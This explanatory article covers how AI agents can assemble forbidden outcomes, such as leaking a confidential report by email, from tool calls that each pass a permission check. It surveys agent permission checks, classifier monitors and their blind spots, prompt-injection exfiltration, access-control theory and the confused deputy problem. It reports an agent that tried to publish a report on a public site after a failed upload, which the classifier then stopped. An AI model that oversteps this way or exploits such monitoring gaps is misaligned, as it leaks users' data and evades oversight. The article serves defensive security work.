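# Harmful outcomes assembled from individually permitted agent actions

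## How an agent's actions are permitted one at a time

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search the web, open files, run programs or send email, so developers add permission checks. Most of these checks decide on one action at a time. An agent can pass every check and still produce a result that its rules forbid. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to use an email tool can send the file's contents to somebody outside. Ordinary programs can fail in this way too, but a programmer has usually fixed the order of their steps in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses its sequence of actions as it goes, based on the task and what it has read so far.

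### One call, from proposal to result

Kim and colleagues define agents as hybrids of conventional software and AI models. The model produces text, and a tool call is one request in that text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the tool-calling cycle in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. The model replies with a call. For a question about the weather in Paris, the call contains the name of a weather tool and the argument "Paris". The application's own code then runs the tool and sends the output back to the model, which either writes its answer or makes another call.

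The model itself executes nothing. Ordinary software holds the request before anything happens, and the permission check sits at that point. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, writes the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the runtime and P the policy in force. PROMPT means that a person decides. Information about earlier calls can reach the check only through Σ, and products differ a good deal in how much they include in it.

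The AI company Anthropic documents six steps for checking a call in the developer version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The call first goes through any "hooks", which are scripts supplied by the developer that can refuse it. The software then checks the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's permission mode and the allow rules, in that order. If none of these decides the outcome, the software calls a function in the developer's application, which may ask a person to decide. An approved call runs and its result goes back to the model. After a refusal, the model receives a notice instead, and the agent can look for another way to do the task.

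The tool's side usually has even less information. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such calls. Its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions, so a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A server that needs continuity, for example to maintain a shopping basket, has to issue an identifier that the model passes back with each later call.

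A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results in order. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, write its core as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed in return. Their 357 recorded runs had 2 to 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3.

### What the usual checks receive

The simplest check is a list of tools, matched by name alone. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context. The order in which rules apply varies by product. Anthropic applies deny rules, then ask, then allow, while Docker's *Permissions* puts allow before ask, so a call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule can prompt a person in one product and run without a prompt in the other. Some lists also classify the tools. The system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve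 Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a language model label each tool once, by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether it reaches outside. It never inspects a call's arguments, so an email tool has the same label whoever the recipient is.

A rule can also limit a tool's arguments, for example by allowing reads in only one folder or web requests to only one domain. Anthropic warns that such patterns are fragile for shell commands, because there are many ways to write the same command, and recommends operating-system restrictions where the limit has to hold. It also explains in its documentation that an allow rule cannot rest on one acceptable parameter value, because that "wouldn't establish that the call is safe overall". Even a perfectly reliable argument rule only compares a value with a pattern, so it cannot check the value's provenance, meaning where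 the value came from and what influenced it.

A classifier is a model that reads the proposed call and approves or blocks it. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), the classifier runs after fixed rules on tool names and suspicious arguments. The rules take about 0.1 milliseconds and the classifier about 800. To avoid false alarms, the classifier skips tools that the designers consider safe, including file reads and web searches, although a web search sends its query to an external server.

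Claude Code's "auto mode" divides actions similarly. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most read-only actions and edits in the working directory go ahead without review, and most other actions go to the classifier. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It does not receive tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that hostile text enters through tool results, and that the agent's prose might lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic accepts that these omissions can hide where information came from. For example, if the user never mentioned a certain job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

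*Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead gives its approver the user's task, the history with shortened tool outputs, the raw command and a report of the command's effects. The approver's instructions are to treat all of this as evidence and obey none of it. These inputs recover much of the missing context, but they also expose the approver to the same hostile text that may have misled the agent.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show the inputs first to avoid exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not allowed to have it. A person may know things that no software has on record, such as which client is about to become a competitor. But each prompt shows only one call, and the harmless-looking reads before it may never have triggered a prompt. People also tire of being asked for permission. Anthropic's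 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. For shell commands, the option "don't ask again" turns one answer into a standing rule for every later session on the same project.

### Three permitted calls and one broken rule

The running example here is Dhodapkar and Pishori's opening case, in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary outside the company. Suppose a company lets its agents read internal reports, write in a working folder and email clients, but an extra rule bars one of the reports from leaving the company. An employee asks the agent to bring a client up to date before a meeting, and the agent makes three tool calls.

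1. It reads the confidential report. The employee may read it, the agent works with the employee's access, and reading changes nothing.
2. It writes a summary to a file in the working folder. This is an ordinary edit, and the employee can delete it.
3. It sends the summary to the client's address. The email tool is on the list of allowed tools and the address is on the list of clients.

Nothing leaves the company until the third call, which looks like any other message to that client. The same email would have broken no rule if the agent had taken its paragraphs from a published press release. Whether the email breaks a rule therefore depends on the first call, and a check on the third call alone has no record of the first.

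A good classifier might still catch the email. Claude Code's default rules require it to block sensitive details in outgoing messages unless the user authorised those details for that recipient, which in principle covers the example. The classifier may be able to apply this rule if the employee's request names the report or the summary is obviously confidential. But if the request mentions only the client, and the summary omits the report's heading and reads like routine business prose, the evidence that it is confidential is in the file read and its result, which the classifier does not receive.

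The employee could also type the rule into the conversation. Claude Code's classifier treats such a statement as grounds to block, but it rereads the conversation at every check, and the rule disappears if the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message. For a hard guarantee Anthropic recommends a deny rule. A deny rule could forbid the reading of the report, or all email to outsiders, and either would prevent the leak. Either would also stop legitimate work, because the company wants its staff to read the report and to write to clients. (Why rules on the parts cannot in general guarantee the whole is the subject of the next section.)

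Evaluations of permission checkers can also overlook sequences of actions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines an action as one call, and labels a call authorised if the task permits the agent to modify every target the call explicitly names. It reports a miss rate, the share of out-of-scope calls that the checker approves, and a false-block rate, the share of authorised calls that the checker blocks. These are sensible measures of a checker's judgment on single calls, but a checker could score zero on both and still approve a forbidden sequence, because no label depends on what the agent did earlier.

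### Four origins of the same result

An outsider may have planted instructions in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows. This is called prompt injection, and in the example it could cause the agent to send the summary to the wrong address. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology's lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a filter for suspicious phrases is a weak defense.

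The user may want the leak, and may split a request that the agent would refuse into parts that it accepts. Kim and colleagues treat people with direct access to an agent's inputs as a separate class of adversary from outsiders, who can only tamper with what the agent retrieves. This distinction matters for permissions because a malicious user will approve each step when prompted, and a classifier that checks for the user's authorisation will find it each time.

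An agent may also pursue a legitimate goal by a forbidden route. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier stopped it. Checking that one call was enough, probably because the destination revealed the problem, which a familiar client's address would not have done. Anthropic's engineers distinguish an "overeager" agent, which oversteps while trying to help, from a misaligned one with a goal of its own, but both can end up making the same call.

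Finally, nobody may have intended the harm. In another of Dhodapkar and Pishori's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the database, reads customers' emails, saves what it needs and sends the summary through an external email service, with the raw customer data still in the message.

Anthropic's list of causes does not include malicious users, but the company concludes that the defence against every cause it does list is to block the action. That is true at the moment of decision, though the cause still determines which parts of the trajectory are trustworthy. Injected text makes the tool results suspect, a malicious user makes the requests suspect, and an agent taking a forbidden route may give misleading explanations. After an honest mistake, all of these may be accurate, and a check that discards them loses good evidence.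 Claude Code's classifier discards the tool results and the agent's explanations but keeps the user's messages, so it depends heavily on the user's good faith.

### Three places to check

An action-level check allows or blocks one tool call at a time, based on that call alone or on the call and a little context. All of the lists, argument limits and approval prompts described above work this way.

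A plan-level check approves or rejects a whole sequence of intended actions before any of them runs. Claude Code's "plan mode" comes close to this. The agent explores and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the software blocks edits until a person approves it. In the running example, the person would see the report and the client's address together in the proposal. Approval ends plan mode, and the session continues under whichever permission mode the user picked.

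A trajectory-level check depends on what has happened so far in the run, or on the finished run. Before the third call, such a check could take into account that the agent had opened the confidential report. The difference from action-level checks is one of degree, since auto mode's classifier receives some earlier calls and the approver in *Shall We Approve?* receives most of the history. Claude Code also has a check that is clearly trajectory-level. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the classifier reviews all of the second agent's actions before the first agent reads the resulting report. If the classifier finds a problem, the software attaches a warning to the report. By then the second agent's calls have already run, including any that sent email.

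## Why safe permissions can add up to a forbidden result

About fifty years ago, computer scientists were asking whether harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. Operating systems of the 1970s let many people share one machine, and a user who gave a colleague access to a file could not be sure where that access might end up. In *On Protection in Operating Systems* (journal version 1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman posed this as a mathematical question and proved that no single method can answer it for every system. Much of the later theory of access control starts from their paper.

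### Whether a right can leak

Their model is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for every subject, meaning a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, since one program can have rights over another. The cell P[s, o] holds the rights subject s has over object o, such as "read", "write" or "own".

Commands change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present, and if they all are, it carries out a fixed list of operations. The model has six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. The command by which an owner lets somebody else read a file looks like this:

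CONFER_read(s₁, s₂, o): if own ∈ P[s₁, o], then enter read into P[s₂, o]

In the paper's example, a process named Sam creates a file named Data, which makes Sam its owner, and then uses this command to let a process named Joe read the file. Joe cannot pass the right on, because the command tests for ownership and Joe owns nothing. This is obvious with two processes and a handful of commands, but not when a system has many commands and each can create the conditions that others require.

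A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence leaks it. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every system unsafe, because owners give rights away on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the owner, and anyone else the owner trusts, from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. The owner can then learn whether the remaining users could spread the right among themselves.

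To prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a right will leak, they showed that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject that represents the cell under the reading head. Each move corresponds to a command that tests for the old rights, deletes them and enters new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever do so, so none can tell,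 for every matrix and set of commands, whether a right will leak.

The proof depends on commands that can create subjects without limit. If a system has at most ten subjects, twenty objects and five kinds of right, it has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different matrices. A program could in principle search them all, although no real computer could finish.

Harrison and colleagues did find one restricted case that an algorithm can decide, in which every command consists of a single operation. Such a command cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so new subjects start out identical and a leak never needs many of them. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, so a program can try every sequence up to that length. But the case is too narrow to be of much use, because even the ordinary command for creating a file has two operations, one to create the file and one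 to make somebody its owner.

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the paper. One was in the proof for single-operation commands, which assumed that deleting a right can never help produce a leak. In their counterexample, a subject has one right over itself, one command deletes that right, and another enters it. Deleting the right and entering it again counts as a leak under the original definition, but no leak occurs without the deletion. They repaired the proof and confirmed its conclusion that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed leak quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

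The other error was in an argument about whether a right to one particular object can leak. Tripunitara and Li replaced the argument with a proof that this question is also undecidable. They doubt that the original definition was the intended one, and prefer to call a system unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which excludes the delete-and-restore case. The problem is undecidable under this definition too, so the main result stands.

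Harrison and colleagues compare this result to the ambiguity of grammars, which is also undecidable in general, although designers of programming languages routinely prove that their own grammars are unambiguous. A company may likewise be able to prove that its own permissions are safe, but no single checker can determine safety for every possible system.

Even a perfect checker would not have caught the leak in the running example, where an agent reads a confidential report and emails a summary to a client. No cell of the access matrix changes during those three calls. The employee could already read the report, and the client never gains the right to open it, but receives its contents in a new object, the email. The matrix records who may do what to which object, but not where the contents go afterwards. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid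 credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there.

### Secure parts, insecure whole

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition in 1982 that concerns information instead of rights. Divide the people around a system into High, who may know its secrets, and Low, who may not. The system has noninterference if nothing that High does affects anything that Low can see. For a system without randomness, this comes to one equation, which must be true of every possible sequence of inputs w:

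low(w) = low(purge(w))

Here low(w) is everything Low sees when the system receives the input sequence w, and purge(w) is w with High's inputs removed. In effect, the condition requires that an outsider see the same thing whatever the secrets are. The summary in the running example fails this test because a different confidential report would have produced a different email.

Noninterference is awkward to enforce because the test compares runs with each other. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the email would have read differently with another report in the folder. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, stresses that properties of this kind belong to the whole set of a system's possible runs (later theorists named them hyperproperties). As a result, removing possible runs from a secure system can make it leak. If any output to Low can occur alongside any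 secret, Low learns nothing about the secret. But if the only runs left are those in which the output happens to equal the secret, Low can read the secret directly.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, found that a system assembled from secure parts is not necessarily secure. Some versions of noninterference allow for the randomness and unpredictable timing of real systems. Two components can each satisfy such a version while the system made by connecting them does not.

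In a textbook example, a device takes two secret bits, a and b, and draws a random bit r. It sends a ⊕ b ⊕ r to the outside world and r to a secret output. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so any bit combined with itself gives 0. An outsider who does not know r sees only a random bit, so the device is secure. Now run a wire from the secret output back to the input for b. This connection looks proper because it carries secret data to a secret input. But b now equals r, so the outside world receives a ⊕ r ⊕ r, which is the secret bit a.

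Feedback causes the failure here, and McCullough suspected that it was the general cause. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of connecting components that preserves it with feedback. Other researchers looked for stronger properties that would survive any connection. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about secrets. McLean proposed a simpler property called separability, under which any possible history of High's activity can occur together with any possible history of Low's. Separability survives feedback, but it suits only systems in which Low cannot affect High either. A company could not meet that condition if its clients' emails change what its staff do next.

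In an agent, each tool result goes back to the model and shapes the next call. Because agents rely on this feedback, the theorem about systems without feedback covers few of them. The theorems that do allow feedback require components with a proven security property, which would be hard to prove for a language model. An engineer who joins two devices can at least inspect the wiring, but an agent chooses the connections between its tools during the run, such as when it decides to put a file reader's output into an email.

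### Rules with several preconditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) applies this line of thought to agents in a much simpler model, which leaves out information altogether and covers only what a set of abilities makes possible. (Spera calls them "capabilities", a word that has another meaning in computer security.) A rule has the form (S, T), where S is a set of abilities that must all be present and T is the set of abilities they then produce. In Spera's example, a travel-booking system can work out the best price only when it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

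The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that A makes reachable. To compute it, start with A and look for rules whose preconditions are all in the set. Add whatever those rules produce, and repeat until a round adds nothing:

C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies inside Cᵢ

The travel system starts with two abilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer. Understanding the request lets it search for flights, hotels and visa requirements. The searches and the customer's profile let it work out pricing, which leads to bookings. After five rounds, the system has all twelve abilities in the example. The last is a discounted package, which needs the flight, hotel and insurance together.

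A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's smallest unsafe case has three abstract elements and one rule. To apply it to the running example, let the elements be read, send and disclose, with disclose forbidden, and let the only rule be ({read, send}, {disclose}).

- cl({read}) = {read}. The rule also needs send, so it does not fire, and the set is safe.
- cl({send}) = {send}. The rule lacks read, so this set is safe as well.
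- cl({read, send}) = {read, send, disclose}. Both preconditions are present, the rule fires, and the closure contains the forbidden element.

So two safe sets can have an unsafe union. In this model, that can happen only when some rule needs several preconditions at once. If every rule had a single precondition, anything reachable from two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone (cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)), and approving each set separately would be enough.

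Every subset of a safe set is safe, so a list of the minimal unsafe sets, those that become safe if any one member is removed, is enough to identify every unsafe set. In the small case, the only minimal unsafe set apart from disclose itself is {read, send}. Spera proposes that a company compute this list in advance and check each proposed collection of tools against it. The same check works for teams of agents. An agent that can only read and an agent that can only send are each safe, but a team containing both is not.

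### What the computation costs

Computing a closure is fast. It takes O(n + mk) time, where n is the number of abilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in a rule, so doubling the number of abilities and rules roughly doubles the time. The access matrix is much harder to analyze because it allows changes that Spera's model leaves out. In Spera's model, the list of abilities is fixed, so nothing like the creation of new subjects can occur, and an ability once gained is never lost.

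Spera also proves that detecting "emergent" abilities, those that single-precondition rules could not have produced, is P-complete. This means that an ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently, but many processors working in parallel probably cannot solve it much faster. The theorem concerns the speed of parallel computers, so Spera goes too far in treating it as a formal reason why audits of separate components fall short. The three-element case is enough to show that such audits fall short.

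Two further claims in the paper are wrong. One is that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean nobody can solve it efficiently. But the paper's own closure algorithm does solve it efficiently. One run on the whole set confirms that it reaches something forbidden, and one run with each member left out confirms that it no longer does, so a set of ten abilities takes eleven runs. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard problem, because there can be so many. If a forbidden result needs ten ingredients and an agent can obtain each of them in two ways, the list has at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries.

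The other mistaken claim is that abilities have diminishing returns, so that a new one adds less to a large set than to a small one. The three-element case contradicts this. Adding send to the empty set enlarges the closure by one element, but adding it to read enlarges the closure by two, because the closure then also gains disclose. Spera relies on diminishing returns to guarantee that a simple step-by-step method of choosing new abilities does nearly as well as the best possible choice, so that guarantee fails too. The theorem about unsafe unions uses neither of these results and is correct.

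### How much this says about real agents

To find out how common joint preconditions are, Spera examined 900 multi-tool trajectories from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. About 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). These dependencies include harmless ones, such as a step that needs both a flight search and a hotel search, and nobody looked for forbidden results. An automatic rule found the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of those trajectories by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The same team processed both benchmarks, and planned replications on two more were still pending. The figure does support the modest conclusion that a model in which each tool leads separately to its own results misdescribes a large share of what agents do.

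Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that rules of the form "if a and b, then c" behave this way, and security researchers have studied the combination of privileges for decades. Nobody disputes the result, so the paper's contribution lies in applying known mathematics.

A more serious problem is that the closure shows what an agent could do, not what it will do. Once an agent has read and send, its closure includes disclose, whether the agent has opened the confidential report, a press release or nothing at all. The model leaves out the order of events, the contents of files and the addresses on emails. A company can reduce the problem by splitting the abilities, for example into "read the confidential report", "read press releases", "email colleagues" and "email clients". An agent that handles only press releases would then count as safe.

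But the agent in the running example would not, and it needs both of its dangerous abilities because its employer wants it to read internal reports and write to clients. The closure marks the agent as unsafe before it has done anything, and the result is the same for a thousand harmless runs as for the one that leaks. Most useful agents are in this position, since an assistant has little to say if it can read nothing private and can't act on what it has read if it can send nothing. For these agents, the closure identifies which combinations need watching, but another method has to monitor them.

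The check also depends on having the necessary rules. If nobody has written down that reading and sending together allow disclosure, the closure of {read, send} contains nothing forbidden and the agent passes. Spera leaves open how to learn such rules reliably from records of past runs.

### Two practical rules about combinations

Practitioners have arrived at lists of dangerous combinations without any of this theory. The best known comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

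- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can use prompt injection to make it fetch the data and send it away. In Spera's notation, this is a single rule with three preconditions, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

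Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated the problem since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. People who assemble their own agents from different makers' tools, as the Model Context Protocol encourages, can't rely on such a fix, because each maker controls only its own tool and none controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. He is deeply suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

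This advice is hard to follow, because an ordinary email assistant has all three ingredients from the start. It reads its owner's private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send replies. The trifecta also covers only data theft by an attacker. The leak in the running example needs just two of the ingredients, because an agent that can read the report and write to the client can cause it by mistake. The third ingredient, untrusted content, gives an attacker a way to cause the leak deliberately.

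Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It names three properties: [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Because [C] includes any change of state, the rule also covers attacks that damage a system without sending anything out.

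Meta describes three hypothetical agents, and each gives up something different.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the remaining one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B: reads the web, knows the user's private details | A person confirms every action, such as a booking or deposit, and the agent cannot visit links it has put together itself |
| Web research assistant | A and C: reads the web, fills in forms and contacts any site | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent sees little private information beyond the request |
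| Internal coding agent | B and C: reaches production systems and changes them | A filter removes material according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly removes |

Following the rule means giving up considerable useful work. The travel assistant cannot book a cheap fare while its user is asleep. The research assistant cannot consult the user's subscriptions, and the coding agent may be unable to read an outside bug report that describes the fault it is trying to fix. Meta acknowledges that some uses people want will not fit the rule, such as background processes in which stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may confirm a request blindly. This leaves a large gap in protection if people approve nearly every prompt, as Anthropic found in Claude Code.

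Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labels every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input together with the ability to change state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he argues that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to anything private, and adds that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta is more careful in its text, where it claims only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. It also says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads internal reports and emails clients, but takes in nothing from outside, has only [B] and [C], so it satisfies the Rule of Two but can still send the confidential summary.

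Both rules, like the closure, depend mainly on which tools an agent holds. Meta allows one exception based on what the agent has done. An agent may begin a session by browsing the internet with [A] and [C], then make a one-way switch to internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate at that moment. Any hostile text it picked up on the web is still in its context, but it can no longer send data out. On the same principle, the agent in the running example could email clients until it opened the confidential report, but not afterwards.

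## The confused deputy problem

An agent can use its legitimate permissions to benefit someone who lacks them. In computer security, such a program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes the account as a nearly true story, with inessential details changed.

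### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file there called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, which contained the company's billing information.

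A user who ran the compiler could ask for debugging output and type the name of a file to receive it. One user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a license to write to it. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

| What the compiler wrote | Who chose the file | Authority that allowed it |
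|---|---|---|
| Debugging output to a user's own file (the normal case) | The user | The user's, which passes to any program the user runs |
| Statistics to STAT | The compiler's programmers | The home files license |
| Debugging output to BILL | The user | The home files license |

Every access check was correct. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to BILL, which it could. It did not check whether the user could write to BILL, because the request came from the compiler.

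Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people were entitled to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff added the license to support the statistics.

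Tymshare then added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose between its own authority and the user's before opening a file. The request for BILL would have failed under the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files.

### Joining the name to the permission

In the accident, the compiler got the file's name from the user and the permission to write to it from the license. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call such permission ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone authorized, so nobody chooses a key. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

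*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let U be a user, D a deputy and (o, r) the right r over the object o. A confused deputy occurs when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence.

The billing file fits the definition, with o as BILL and r as "write", but so does the statistics file. The user cannot write to STAT, but the compiler can, and it does so because the user ran it, even though this is what the staff wanted. The computer scientist Alan Karp (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, separates the two cases by defining a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". The user designated BILL, while the compiler's programmers designated STAT.

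Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it.

1. When the staff install the compiler, they give it a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through the first capability and the debugging output through the second.

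The user has no capability for the file BILL, so cannot pass one on. Typing "BILL" achieves nothing, because the compiler no longer gets access to a file from its name. The compiler also doesn't need to examine file names or know what else is in the directory.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access lists differ in how a program refers to a file, which the access matrix of the previous section leaves out. In the matrix, an access list is a column, recording who may use one file, and a program's capabilities are a row. Many people have thought that these are two ways to store the same information. But with access lists, programs need a separate system of names, and a name can come from anybody. Miller and colleagues add that distinct keys are not enough by themselves to prevent misuse, because a program that accepts a name and then tries every key it has until one works is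 as easy to misuse as Hardy's compiler.

### Close's argument about three parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* (2009) argues that better access control lists (ACLs) cannot solve the problem once an interaction involves more than two parties. A correct decision requires information that is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. The final check can identify who sent the last message but not who chose the resource.

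Close (2009) gave an example on a mailing list for web standards. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service. The photo site asks for a new print job, and the printing site replies with an address at the storage service. The photo site then uses its own authority to write the photo to that address. But the printing site chose the address, and it could have supplied the address of one of the photo site's own files. The request would genuinely come from the photo site, which owns the file, so the storage service's access list would correctly allow it. Under capabilities, the printing site would have to send a capability for that file, which it doesn't have.

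Anne van Kesteren (2009), of the browser company Opera, wrote in reply to Close's paper that a web page could put untrusted code in a frame with its own identity. That helps when an advertisement shares its host page's identity, but the photo site and the printing site already have separate identities. Van Kesteren also expected browsers to start sending a list of every site in a chain of requests. Miller answered that the proposed standard only postponed the problem by one level, and pointed to Close's example. Miller seems to be right, because the printing site in that example doesn't forward a request. It only supplies an address in a reply, so a list of requesters would omit it.

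Other replies questioned whether the argument should decide how to build the web. Maciej Stachowiak (2009) of Apple doubted that comparing formal properties could settle how to design security systems. Adam Barth knew of no experiment that could settle the dispute, and warned that mixing capabilities with access control in one system has its own dangers. These are reasonable objections to rebuilding the web around capabilities, but they do not show how an access list could make the right decision in Close's example.

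### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Capabilities do not guarantee that a program is free of confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), using what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of these attacks. The definition requires that, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value there directly.

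Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the file, but they fail when the deputy already holds the right reference and the attacker affects only what the deputy writes through it. In the simplest example, a deputy copies data from a location the attacker can change to one the attacker cannot. The attacker passes no reference to the deputy, so a capability system has nothing to block. In another example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls.

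Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities stop every confused deputy attack if programs are restricted in certain ways, but concede that these restrictions would make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Fully tracking each value's provenance also stops every such attack without these restrictions, though it slows programs down.

A programmer can also undo the protection that capabilities provide. In Karp's discussion, William Leslie points out that a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let a client pick one. The client then designates the resource and the deputy supplies the authority, as in Hardy's story.

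### The agent as deputy

An agent with access to its user's files and email is in much the same position as the compiler. It gets its authority from one party and reads text from others, and that text can name a file or a recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case. The agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance. Its authority may have passed through several people, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, whereas Hardy's user typed it as an explicit argument. In the thefts that Willison catalogued, such as the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, an agent used its user's authority to read private data for an attacker's benefit.

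*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for a narrower case, in which the agent has a permission that its own user lacks. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with an administrator's access. The remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions. This would change nothing in the running example, because the employee is allowed to read the confidential report. If a stranger's text causes the agent to send the report out, the stranger is the one who lacks authority, and the access check has no record of the stranger.

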